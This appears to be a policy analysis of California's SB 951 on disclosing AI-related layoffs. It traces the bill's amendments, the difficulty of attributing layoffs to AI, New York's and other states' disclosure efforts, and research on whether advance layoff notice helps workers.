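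The first draft also covered two ways of cutting work without laying off employees: reducing hours by the equivalent of at least 25% of total workforce time, and ending contracts because of AI. Reyes removed both in March. The hours rule would have been especially hard to apply because employers would have had to separate the effect of new software from ordinary schedule changes over a year.

Independent contractors counted toward the threshold until July. If they hadn't counted, a company could have avoided giving notice by relying on freelancers and then replacing them with AI. The Chamber and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected to counting them. Local governments objected that they might owe back pay and benefits to people who worked for a private contractor.

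In April, the Chamber asked for four changes to bring the bill closer to Cal-WARN: 60 days' notice, a minimum of 75 employees, similar notice contents, and the exclusion of contractors. By July 2, the layoff rules included all four.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations lists the May changes as the author's amendments. It explains that they aligned the notice period with Cal-WARN and that the 25% threshold had captured small businesses. The June increase from 25 to 50 workers has no stated reason, but it was probably a concession to employers, since it came 12 days after a committee hearing for which the Chamber had complained that 25 was far below Cal-WARN's threshold.

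Newsom's 2023 veto of AB 1356 may also have mattered. That bill would have extended Cal-WARN's notice period from 60 to 90 days for all mass layoffs. He could also have vetoed a bill that required 90 days only for AI layoffs, but none of the committee analyses gives this as a reason for the change.

### First bid on other jobs

Companies often hire for some jobs while cutting others, so a worker could lose a job to AI while the same employer filled a suitable opening with someone from outside. The right of first bid addressed this problem. The unions said it would "mitigate the impact on incumbent workers".

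The drafts described the first-bid right in a single sentence, which did not specify how long the right lasted, whether a worker had to be qualified for the opening, or what happened if several people bid on the same job. Employers would have had to state in the notice whether retraining was available, but not to provide it. If a bank replaced its call center staff with AI and hired machine-learning engineers, the right would have been of little use to most of the people it laid off.

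The Chamber called the right vague and said it would turn a notice law into "a retention and rehiring mandate". It warned that companies might struggle to hire people with the skills that new technology required. The seriousness of that problem depended on what "first bid" meant, because a right to be hired could have burdened employers much more than a right only to apply before outsiders.

Public employers had a stronger objection because many already follow detailed rules about who gets a vacancy. School districts, for example, give laid-off staff the right to return to the same type of job for 39 months, based on seniority. A teacher's aide waiting to return could have lost the job to someone AI had displaced more recently. In May, Reyes added an exception for conflicts with union contracts. County and city groups replied that employers, unions and eventually courts would have to decide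 what counted as a conflict.

The first-bid rule was dropped on July 2, when Reyes agreed to move the layoff provisions into Cal-WARN. The Assembly privacy committee had pointed out that Cal-WARN gives no such right to other laid-off workers. Two people could lose jobs at the same company on the same day, one because of software and the other because of falling sales, and only the first would have had a claim on other openings. The committee listed this among the concerns that the move would address, which is reasonably good evidence of why the rule was dropped. Legislators could instead have given the right to everyone in a mass layoff, but that would have been a much bigger change to Cal-WARN.

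### Protection from discharge

The first drafts barred employers with more than 100 workers from dismissing anyone affected by an AI displacement until 90 days after giving notice. This would have stopped a company from announcing a layoff and then finding a pretext to dismiss people early.

The Chamber objected that the ban had no exception for misconduct. An employee who stole from the company the day after receiving a notice could have kept the job for three months. The Senate labor committee's staff raised the same problem, and on April 9 Reyes amended the ban to allow discharge for "reasonable and substantiated cause". The same amendment extended the ban to employers of all sizes.

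Even with this exception, the rule would have substantially changed employers' obligations. California employers can usually dismiss workers without giving a reason, unless a contract or another law prevents it. Under the bill, they would have had to be ready to justify any dismissal during the notice period. Lawmakers dropped this protection along with the first-bid rule on July 2. The privacy committee gave the same explanation for both changes, that workers displaced by AI would have had rights that other laid-off workers lacked.

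### The hiring disruption notice

The hiring disruption notice lasted longest of the major rules that legislators dropped. An employer would have had to tell the EDD when AI led it to stop hiring permanently for an occupation or position, even if nobody lost a job. By July, the notice had to include:

- how many positions occupied in the previous quarter the employer would not fill, with their occupations and locations
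- what the people in those positions did
- the type of technology involved and who supplied it
- whether the employer had created other jobs as a result, and which ones

Neither layoff notices nor unemployment claims provide this information. Reporting new jobs alongside lost ones would also have given a fairer picture of AI's effect than counting losses alone. But the notice would have missed part of what it was meant to measure, because a company that canceled next year's graduate hiring program could have reported zero if nobody had held those positions in the previous quarter. A company could also have avoided filing by describing a hiring freeze as a pause.

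The notice would have burdened even employers making very small changes. Staff of the Assembly labor committee recommended in June that the bill set a minimum number of positions, but Reyes never added one. The July 2 version also removed the minimum workplace size. Under that version, a dental practice with four employees would have had to notify the state if it decided not to replace its receptionist because patients now booked online. The August 13 version restored the 75-person minimum, but a larger workplace could still have had to give notice over a single unfilled position.

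The July version of the bill added a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to file a hiring notice, with no obvious limit on the number of days. An employer that went a year without filing could apparently have owed $182,500, compared with at most $30,000 for failing to file a layoff notice.

Enforcement would have been difficult because a decision not to hire is much harder to detect than a mass layoff. The Labor Commissioner's office expected to need outside AI experts and "lengthy investigations" to find out whether an employer had stopped hiring without reporting it.

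Counties opposed the notice because it covered public agencies too. The Rural County Representatives of California (RCRC) objected in its *Bill of the Week* (August 20, 2026) that an agency could have to report simply because it left a vacancy unfilled after technology made its work more efficient. Budgets, recruitment problems and demand for services also influence such decisions, and the bill did not define when AI's part in them was "substantial". The unions' main argument for the notice was that legislators needed to know how AI affected hiring as well as layoffs. A less demanding rule, such as an annual report from large employers with no judgment about the cause, could have met some of both sides' concerns.

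The next day, an amendment to Reyes's bill replaced the notice with the EDD study of AI and hiring, which may recommend a similar notice. The Senate's final floor analysis records the change but gives no reason. Cost and opposition from public agencies are both plausible explanations. By then, the hiring notice was the only part of the bill that still applied to public agencies, so removing it meant the bill no longer covered them. The League of California Cities, the University of California and the rural counties' group had all sought amendments. The list of opponents that Senate staff verified on August 26 included none of the three but still included the Chamber and most other business groups.

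Another 2026 bill, AB 2530, would have extended Cal-WARN itself to public agencies. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, so public agencies got no new layoff-notice duties that year.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and duplicate data

The early drafts required employers to name the AI system behind a layoff, name its supplier, and explain why they used the system. The Chamber said this could reveal trade secrets and business strategy, and that Cal-WARN does not make employers disclose their budgets when they blame a layoff on economic conditions. The unions wanted the data to guide policy, but policymakers probably don't need product names to see which kinds of work AI is replacing.

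Reyes gave way in stages. In May, the type of system replaced its name, in June the explanation went, and on August 21 the supplier did. (The Assembly's analysis of the August 21 version still lists the supplier, but the text doesn't.)

The Chamber then complained that the bill did not define a "category or type" of AI. For example, it said, an employer that automates document drafting could accurately call its tool "generative AI" or "productivity automation software", and another company might describe the same tool differently. This is a fair criticism of the final law, because inconsistent labels will make the notices harder to compare.

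Lawsuits were another concern. Earlier drafts would have let anyone report a suspected violation to the Labor Commissioner, including people with no connection to the company. The Chamber predicted that speculative news stories would lead to a flood of complaints, though the drafts did require evidence, such as a company's securities filings or its officials' public statements. Such complaints could have been a useful check on a chief executive who told investors that AI had replaced staff but had not notified the state. Reyes removed the provision on June 22.

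The Chamber also cited a study of California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets workers sue on the state's behalf over labor violations. The study found that businesses paid about $824 million in settlements in fiscal year 2022–23 in matters where PAGA claims and WARN notices overlapped. This is weak evidence that longer notice would cause more lawsuits, because a company in financial trouble may both lay people off and underpay them, and former employees have less to lose by suing.

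In its July letter, the Chamber argued that legislators should wait for the Cal-WARN review Newsom had ordered in May. Reyes argued for acting sooner because, without better data, the government could respond only after workers had lost their livelihoods. Waiting might have produced a clearer law, but it would have delayed the new disclosures by at least a year.

By August, the Chamber was also arguing that the state's unemployment tracker already collected the occupation, industry and region of people who lost their jobs. But the tracker doesn't show why a layoff happened or give advance warning of it. The notices would be better used alongside the tracker, and the unions had described them as something to combine with other sources.

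### Costs and votes

The EDD estimated that SB 951 would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. It warned that the necessary computer changes could make the planned start date of January 1, 2027 "operationally infeasible". The Senate Committee on Appropriations included these figures in its May 4 analysis of the April version and repeated them after the May amendments.

By August, the EDD's cost estimate had fallen to about $10,000 in one-time costs and $100,000 a year, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee doesn't explain the drop. One likely reason is that the spring drafts required a public database of individual notices, while the later ones let the EDD post summaries alongside its existing Cal-WARN reports.

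Enforcement had become the larger expense. The Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend about $1.5 million in the first year and $1.4 million a year after that, with the hiring notice creating more of the work than the layoff disclosures. The University of California also expected significant costs to review its own hiring decisions. Dropping the hiring notice should have removed much of this expense, but the Senate's August 31 analysis of the final bill repeated the earlier estimates.

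SB 951 passed all six committees that voted on it, then passed the Assembly 56 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 10 in the final votes on August 31. (LegiScan's roll call lists the Senate vote as 30 to 10.) In May, the Senate had voted 28 to 9 for the stronger version, which still included the right of first bid, the protection from discharge and the hiring notice. The concessions therefore made almost no difference to the Senate vote.

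## Can anyone tell when AI caused a layoff?

An employer can often tell from its own records whether software has taken over the work of the people it is laying off, but outsiders mostly depend on what employers choose to report. SB 951 relies on that reporting too, but New York has asked about automation on its layoff notices since March 2025, and in the first year no employer reported that automation had played a part. Yet in the first 11 months of 2026, employers nationwide publicly attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI.

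### Four ways AI can lead to job cuts

People who say that AI caused a layoff may mean different things. AI may have taken over the work, or the company may have cut staff to pay for AI. The company may have cut staff early because it expects AI to save labor later. Or it may have lost customers who now use AI instead.

| What happened | Example | Does SB 951 require a disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
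| Software took over the work | A law firm's software reviews documents that paralegals used to read | Yes, if this is a substantial cause of a covered layoff |
| The employer wanted money for AI | A software company cuts its sales team to pay for data centers | Probably not |
| The employer expects savings later | A manufacturer cuts its planners a year before a new system is due | Unclear |
| Customers switched to AI | A tutoring company loses students to chatbots | Probably not |

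These answers follow from SB 951's trigger, which requires that the technology be replacing or automating jobs. The tutoring company's students have stopped paying for the work, but the company hasn't automated anyone's job. The manufacturer is a harder case. Legislators evidently had planned automation in mind, since employers must list the job functions that "will be automated", but a company that cuts planners in the hope that some future system will handle their work may not have automated anything yet.

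Companies often give several of these reasons at once. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff. Meta wanted to offset its spending on AI infrastructure and to prepare for workers becoming more efficient with AI. SB 951 probably doesn't cover cuts made to offset spending, but it might cover cuts made because of the expected efficiency. Nobody outside Meta could say how many of the cuts were for each reason.

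Some counts don't separate layoffs by reason. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a page on Layoffs.fyi, includes any technology layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the purpose was to fund AI investment, replace people or respond to a market that AI had disrupted. This is a reasonable way to follow AI's overall effect on the industry, but the total will include layoffs that an employer could properly leave out of an SB 951 disclosure.

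### A chatbot, falling sales and 60 support jobs

Even when software clearly has taken over some of the work, it can be hard to say how many jobs it eliminated. Suppose a retailer has a support center in Fresno with 120 employees, each of whom answers about 1,000 requests a month. Sales fall by a sixth, and requests fall with them, from 120,000 a month to 100,000. At about the same time, the retailer introduces a chatbot that answers 40% of the remaining requests. The number of people it now needs is:

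100,000 requests × 0.6 left for people ÷ 1,000 per person = 60

The retailer lays off the other 60. How many of those jobs did the chatbot eliminate?

If you count the drop in sales first, it eliminates 20 of the 120 jobs, and the chatbot eliminates 40 of the remaining 100. If you count the chatbot first, it eliminates 48 jobs, and the drop in sales eliminates 12 more. The chatbot's share of the job cuts is 67% or 80% depending on the order, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Both shares are large enough that AI was surely a substantial cause.

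Neither the chatbot nor the drop in sales would alone have caused enough layoffs to require a Cal-WARN notice. The retailer would have laid off 20 people without the chatbot and 48 without the drop in sales.

The retailer would probably have to disclose the chatbot under SB 951 even if it bought it only because sales were falling, which may well be true. The retailer might argue that this motive makes the layoff an economic one, but disclosure depends on whether technology replaced the jobs, not on why the employer adopted it.

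The calculation so far assumes that every request takes the same amount of work, which is unlikely. Chatbots tend to handle the easy ones. Say the 40,000 requests that the chatbot answers would have taken a person 4 minutes each, and the other 60,000 take 12 minutes:

(40,000 × 4) ÷ (40,000 × 4 + 60,000 × 12) = 160,000 ÷ 880,000 = 18%

The chatbot answers 40% of the requests but does only 18% of the work, about as much as 18 people did. Together with the 20 jobs lost to falling sales, that explains 38 of the 60 layoffs. The retailer may have cut the other 22 because it is willing to let customers wait longer, or because it expects the chatbot to improve. It may also have wanted to cut costs anyway and found the chatbot a convenient explanation.

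In this version AI accounts for 30% of the layoffs. SB 951 doesn't set a percentage for "substantial". California's standard jury instructions for injury cases use a similar phrase, "substantial factor", for a cause that is more than remote or trivial, even if it isn't the only one. If a court borrowed that meaning, 30% would probably be enough. Until a court rules, an employer could decide in good faith that 30% isn't substantial and leave the chatbot out of the notice.

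An employer that does disclose must also report how many of the layoffs are substantially due to the technology. The retailer could defend 18, 40 or 48, and perhaps even 60, since the chatbot contributed to the decision about the whole team. All 120 employees answered the same pool of requests, so no one can identify which employees the chatbot replaced.

### Which records would show the cause?

The retailer's support logs would be the best place to start. They should show how many requests the chatbot closed, how long employees used to spend on similar ones, and how many customers came back to a human afterwards. The last number matters because a chatbot doesn't save much work if an employee still has to solve the problem.

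Dates can also help show whether AI caused a layoff. If managers approved the layoffs in March and the chatbot went live in June, it had not taken over any work when they decided, though they may have expected it to. The chatbot's budget request might state how many jobs it was supposed to eliminate. Because managers write the request before anyone disputes the cause of the layoffs, it is more believable than a later explanation, but it is only a forecast.

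Hiring after the layoff can also be evidence of its cause. If the retailer takes on 40 support agents through a contractor abroad six months later, the chatbot probably replaced fewer people than the notice claimed.

A comparison between teams would be better evidence than any of these. Suppose the retailer introduced the chatbot only in English, and its English- and Spanish-language teams lost the same share of sales. The difference in how much work the two teams had left would be a fair estimate of the chatbot's effect. Companies that introduce software in stages may have the data for this, but they rarely have a reason to do the calculation.

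Employers don't have to attach any of these records to a notice, so the EDD will normally see only the employer's conclusion. The Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books in an investigation, and workers who sue can demand documents, but both require someone to suspect a violation first. AI exposure scores can't show whether AI caused a particular layoff either, because they depend only on the occupation.

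### What New York asked, and what employers answered

New York was the first state to test whether employers would volunteer this information. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025, and the state's Department of Labor added a question about automation to its layoff-notice form in March. Employers check a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to *New York WARN Act* (2026), a National Law Review article from the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Those who check it must name the technology.

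Descriptions of the question on New York's form vary. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes a mandatory checkbox for job losses "related to" innovation or automation. That is arguably broader than "contributed", since a layoff to pay for data centers is related to AI even if AI replaced nobody. But the Hunton article notes that New York changed its form without changing the statute, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer.

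New York's law, which requires 90 days' notice, covers some layoffs that Cal-WARN does not. It can apply to a layoff of 25 full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. In July 2026, a nurses' union blamed AI for the layoff of 12 nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). A layoff of 12 is too small to require notice even under New York's law, so the state's form could not have recorded it.

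After nearly a year, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None of the employers gave AI as a reason. The Hunton article reported the same result in May 2026. Employers had cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcies, sales of the business and relocations.

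In December, Giella again reported no AI notices, but she was describing "the year since" the change and gave no number of filings, so she may have been repeating the spring count. It is therefore unclear whether any employer checked the box in the second half of 2026.

The result came up in the debate over SB 951, when the Silicon Valley Leadership Group told legislators that New York had received more than 160 notices and that none attributed layoffs "solely" to AI. This understates the result. About 160 employers had filed more than 750 notices. The state had asked whether technology contributed to the layoffs, not whether it was the only cause, and employers didn't report even a partial role.

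### Where the figure of 142,393 comes from

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce, sorted by the reasons employers give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January through November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Giella reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, up from 54,694 a year earlier.

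The count covers plans, some of which will take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Workers affected by such a plan may keep their jobs for another three years or retire before the company has to lay anyone off. A WARN notice, by contrast, covers specific layoffs in the next few months.

Challenger's Ohio figures suggest that it assigns many cuts to the company's home state, wherever the workers are. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, jumped from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. If Challenger counts cuts this way, the 137,050 it lists for California in 2026 include jobs in other places and miss California jobs at companies based elsewhere.

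A few large announcements can also dominate a month. Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They attributed about 8,700 more to AI over the next three months, then 20,992 in November. Giella quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that the companies citing AI in November were consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms.

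Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Challenger, which began tracking AI in 2023, had counted 214,218 by the end of November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the firm's report. Without November, Challenger's total would be about 193,000, so Goldman's count is about 8% higher for roughly the same period.

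The two totals are close, but both could be wrong because they depend on what companies say about their own layoffs. If companies tend to exaggerate or hide AI's role, that would skew both totals.

| | New York's form | Challenger | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Workers in legally required notices | Announced job cuts, including long-term plans | Layoffs |
| Who decides that AI was a cause | The employer, in a filing to the state | The employer, in its announcement | The company |
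| Area | New York | United States | Not stated by Fortune |
| Period | March 2025 to about February 2026 | January to November 2026 | May 2023 to October 2026 |
| AI total | 0 of about 28,300 | 142,393 of 692,510 | 208,000 |

### Why did no New York employer check the box?

One possibility is that AI was displacing few workers. This explains more of New York's result than it might seem from the contrast with 142,393, because most of the New York notices date from 2025, when employers blamed AI much less often. From January through November 2025, employers blamed AI for just under 5% of the cuts in Challenger's count. At that rate, AI would account for about 1,300 of the 28,300 jobs in New York's notices, perhaps at only a handful of employers.

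Labor-market data also give some support to this explanation. Elena Magrini, an economist at the analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that her firm was not seeing AI replace workers "en masse". California's tracker had found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations either. Both findings give reason to doubt that AI layoffs were common, but they don't rule them out.

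But New York's box covered any "technological innovation or automation", which would include a warehouse robot or a self-checkout machine as well as AI. It is hard to believe that automation contributed to none of 750 notices, so some employers almost certainly left the box blank when they should have checked it.

The question's vagueness is probably part of the reason. An employer that didn't know whether the box was optional, what counted as automation, or how much automation had to contribute to a layoff could easily justify leaving the box blank. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

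Employers may also have feared bad publicity. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified their reluctance as an obstacle before the form changed. Fortune (2024) describes one such case at the delivery company UPS, whose chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. Salespeople, for example, could now write proposals without asking pricing experts for guidance. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

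The software company HubSpot gave a similarly mixed explanation when it cut about 660 jobs. According to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, its chief executive told employees that the layoffs were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies" but that the company had adopted an AI-focused strategy and needed to move faster. Both statements could be true, so an employer in that position and a newspaper might both be honest if the employer left New York's box blank and the newspaper called the cuts AI-related.

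Other companies may exaggerate AI's role, since investors are likely to prefer a company that is automating to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. The Assembly privacy committee cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a job-search website, in which 59% admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey is only moderately good evidence, because managers can emphasize a cause that is real and Resume.org wants press coverage.

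Outsiders also make their own judgments about which layoffs involve AI. The unions behind SB 951 listed Amazon among companies with AI-related job cuts in 2025. When Amazon announced another 16,000 layoffs in January 2026, it said it needed to make decisions faster. A company could want fewer layers of management for that reason with or without AI.

Employers could both hide and exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, depending on the audience. A chief executive can impress investors by describing what AI does for the company, while the lawyer who fills in the state's form has no reason to volunteer anything. If employers do both, Challenger's count would be too high and New York's too low.

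Researchers could test this by finding companies that publicly blamed AI for a layoff and checking what they told New York about the same layoff. If a company told investors that software had replaced 500 people in Manhattan but left the box blank, it misled either its investors or the state. If most of the companies that blamed AI had no covered layoffs in New York, the state's count of zero would be much less suspicious. This check would be more informative than comparing national and state totals, which cover different companies and months.

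The evidence doesn't point to a single cause, but underreporting is the one that matters for California. SB 951 fixes some of New York's mistakes by requiring the disclosure in the statute itself and defining AI. But an employer that doesn't want to mention AI can usually give another reason for a layoff.

### Connecticut, Congress and New York's next attempt

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act added AI to the state's layoff notices in October 2026. Giella writes that employers must issue WARN notices "to evaluate" whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. She most likely means that an employer filing a notice must tell the state whether the cuts are connected to such changes.

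If so, Connecticut's test is looser than California's. A layoff to pay for AI is connected to AI, and perhaps a layoff at a company whose customers have switched to chatbots is too. Employers would find it harder to argue that AI's role was too small to mention, but the state would learn less from each positive answer. The rule has been in force for only about two months, which is too short to judge how employers are responding.

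The proposed federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, separately from layoff notices. The department would compile the data into a public report. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining.

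A national report could include layoffs too small for a WARN notice, and it would let researchers compare states. But it would not give workers advance warning, and it would still depend on employers to decide which layoffs were related to AI. Congress had not passed either version by early December, and both will lapse when its current term ends in January 2027.

New York legislators have proposed several ways to get better answers. Senator Cooney's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* would write the AI disclosure into the state's WARN law, which should end doubt about whether employers have to answer. Another bill, the automation displacement protection act, uses the same phrase as SB 951, "in whole or in substantial part", but has much heavier consequences. The National Law Review article describes a 90-day transition period for affected workers and fines of up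 to $10,000 a day for willful violations.

A third bill, which has gone furthest, would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on their hiring and business practices. Both houses of the New York legislature passed it in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Supporters were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

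The Hunton article describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same bill, with a higher size threshold. That version would have required companies to report how often they used AI, along with their job losses, job gains and unfilled positions. If that requirement survived, researchers could compare employment at companies that use AI heavily with employment at similar companies that don't. They would no longer have to rely entirely on employers' own explanations for job cuts.

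## Does earlier notice help workers who lose their jobs?

Earlier notice helps some workers move straight from one job to the next, and in Sweden it also raised their pay in the new job for a year or two. Most people who receive notice still spend time out of work. Extending the notice period from 60 to 90 days, which California legislators considered and dropped, would probably help workers modestly. Researchers have measured the cost to employers only roughly.

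### How notice could help, and what it could cost

Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for years. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) compares displaced workers with similar people who were not displaced. A year after losing their jobs, the displaced workers earned 24% less, and after ten years they still earned 8% less. A month or two of notice can make up only part of that loss.

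Advance notice gives workers time to retrain and get help from public services. It also lets them look for a new job while they are still being paid, so they have less reason to take the first offer.

The drawbacks of earlier notice fall mostly on the employer. Workers who know they are leaving may put in less effort, and some will leave before the employer can spare them. They have good reason to leave early, since *Displaced workers, early leavers, and re-employment wages* finds that people who leave a distressed firm early earn higher wages in their next job. Employers may also hire fewer people if layoffs become more expensive.

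Employers bear the cost of early notice, while workers get the benefit. An employer that knows a layoff is coming therefore has little reason to tell anyone, even when the warning would be worth more to the workers than it would cost the company. This is the main economic argument for requiring notice by law.

### Sweden's extra notice at age 55

The best evidence comes from a rule in Swedish union contracts. Many agreements for private-sector office staff give workers six extra months' notice if they are over 55 and have been with the firm for ten years. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024; published in The Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025) used official records from 2005 to 2016 to compare laid-off workers just under 55 with those just over. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the comparison largely avoids the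 problem that employers choose whom to warn.

Actual notice rose by about 2.6 months at age 55, from an average of 6.7 months. The increase was less than six months partly because not everyone over 55 qualified and some workers took money instead. Workers just over 55 stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent almost 1.3 months less without a job. They did not start new jobs sooner, but they were on the payroll for more of their job search.

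Workers just over 55, who had longer notice, also found better-paid jobs. They took an average pay cut of 6.1% when they changed employers, compared with 9.3% for workers just under 55. Nearly all of this gap came from people who went directly from one employer to the next. The gap disappeared within two years, as the workers with shorter notice moved on to better-paid jobs.

Severance pay also rose at the age limit, by about half a month's wage. Cederlöf and colleagues separated its effect from that of notice by using the fact that younger workers got larger payments when many of the coworkers laid off with them were over 55. An extra month of notice reduced time without work by 0.6 months over two years and raised pay in the new job by 1.7%. Severance worth about a month's salary increased time without work by 1.5 months and had no clear effect on later pay.

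That result matters in California, where employers can pay people for the 60 days without keeping them at work. If those workers behave like the Swedes who took severance, they will get the money but not the same help in finding work. The comparison is imperfect, because someone on paid leave may still be an employee and can tell recruiters so. Being employed seems to help, since Swedish workers who still had jobs were 12% to 29% more likely to find a new one than unemployed workers who searched the same amount.

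### What the extra notice cost

Cederlöf and colleagues also estimated how much output employers lost. They compared companies that laid off a similar share of their staff but had to give different lengths of notice because their workers differed in age and seniority. Workers' productivity fell by about 37% after they received notice, the average of estimates ranging from roughly 28% to 46%.

Longer notice also delayed layoffs, which kept people in jobs that were no longer worth keeping when they could have been working elsewhere. The study combines these costs with the workers' gains, all measured in months of pay per laid-off worker:

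| | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Workers' extra earnings | +1.60 |
| Severance, which only moves money from employer to worker | −0.44 |
| Lower productivity after notice | −0.49 |
| Delayed layoffs | −0.38 |
| Net gain in production | +0.29 |

The net gain is small and uncertain. Its standard error is 0.35 months' pay, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.4 months' pay to a gain of 1.0. The case for longer notice looks better for the government, because longer notice raises tax revenue and reduces spending on unemployment benefits. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate the government's gain at 0.41 months' pay, also with a wide margin of error.

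The calculation leaves out any effect on hiring, which could change the result. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, recommends a "light touch" in dismissal rules so that they do not discourage companies from creating jobs. *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study which concluded that exposure to federal WARN can make companies less flexible and hold back innovation and growth. Neither source shows how many jobs would be lost by requiring an extra month of notice.

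### US workers who got more notice

Most US research relies on a government survey that asks people who lost jobs how much notice they had and how long they were out of work. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (Bhagia, 2023) used it to compare 2,216 workers who had more than two months' notice with 1,959 who had one to two months. Of the workers with shorter notice, 14.7% went to a new job without any unemployment. Longer notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points.

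After 12 weeks, 56.6% of the workers with longer notice had found work, compared with 48.7% of the others, but by week 48 the two groups were almost level. Bhagia argues that this happened because longer notice lets the most employable people leave early, so those still looking for work later are, on average, less employable.

An older study fits this pattern. *The Effect of Advance Notification of Plant Closings on Unemployment* (Addison and Portugal, 1987) found that notice mainly shortened unemployment for people who drew no unemployment benefits, and particularly for those who left before the plant closed.

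Such comparisons are prone to selection bias because employers that give long notice differ from other employers, and so do their workers. In Bhagia's sample, the people with longer notice had spent two more years in their jobs and were more likely to have lost them in a plant closure. Long service could make it harder to find a new job, while a closure could carry less stigma than being picked for a layoff. Bhagia reweighted the sample so that the groups matched on age, education, industry, pay and other recorded traits. Reweighting can't correct for differences the survey didn't cover. For example, well-run companies may both warn their staff early and help them find jobs.

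State notice laws help isolate the effect of notice, because workers don't choose whether their state has one. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) covers 17,086 displaced workers and seven states, including California, that passed notice laws between 2003 and 2019. The laws raised the share of workers who got at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. The paper estimates that getting this much notice made workers about 5 percentage points less likely to have a period without work.

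The second estimate is shaky. The laws changed so few people's notice that the standard method gave an implausible drop in joblessness of 72 to 79 points. Malik and Rabier then used a method that focuses on workers who probably got notice because of the law, which produced the more believable figure. Bhagia also argues that comparisons between states can be misleading here, because California and New York introduced their laws after recessions, when job prospects were changing anyway.

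The 4-percentage-point rise in notice that Malik and Rabier found would be hard to detect in a single state's survey answers, so it may not conflict with *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, which found that broader state laws had no clear effect. Even if both of Malik and Rabier's findings are right, the overall effect of a state law is very small. Of every 1,000 displaced workers, about 40 more would get at least 30 days' notice, and two of those 40 would avoid a period without work.

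### Do services during the notice period work?

OTA (1986), the office that then advised Congress on technology, assessed programs for displaced workers and called an early start a key element in helping people find or train for new jobs.

Rapid response teams start quickly. The US Department of Labor's *Rapid Response under WIA* (2013), which uses data from 2007 and 2008, found that the teams contacted employers within a day or two of a notice and held first meetings with workers within 13 days. Their work lasted from one week to eight weeks or more. They rarely tried to prevent a layoff, because most employers had already decided. The evaluation describes the teams' work but did not test whether it helped workers find jobs sooner.

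*Do caseworker meetings prevent unemployment?* (Homrighausen and Oberfichtner, 2024) reports on an experiment in Germany with about 10,500 people who expected to lose their jobs. Employment offices invited a random half to meet a caseworker as soon as possible and the rest only shortly before their jobs ended. According to the preliminary results, the early invitation raised the share of people who had any meeting by 16 percentage points, from 50%, but had no effect on how many became unemployed or on participants' later employment or earnings.

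One reason is that 42% of the participants had not lost their jobs six months later, often because the employer had renewed a temporary contract. But the early meetings also did not help those who lost their jobs, and people did not change how they searched for work.

Laid-off blue-collar workers in Sweden get more intensive help under a union agreement. A personal coach helps them write applications and practice for interviews, usually before their last day at work. Andersson (2018), in *Early counselling of displaced workers*, compared workers on either side of the one-year employment requirement for coaching. Coaching did not reduce unemployment or raise income, but the next job lasted longer. These results apply to workers with short tenure, many of whom lost their jobs in the 2008–09 financial crisis.

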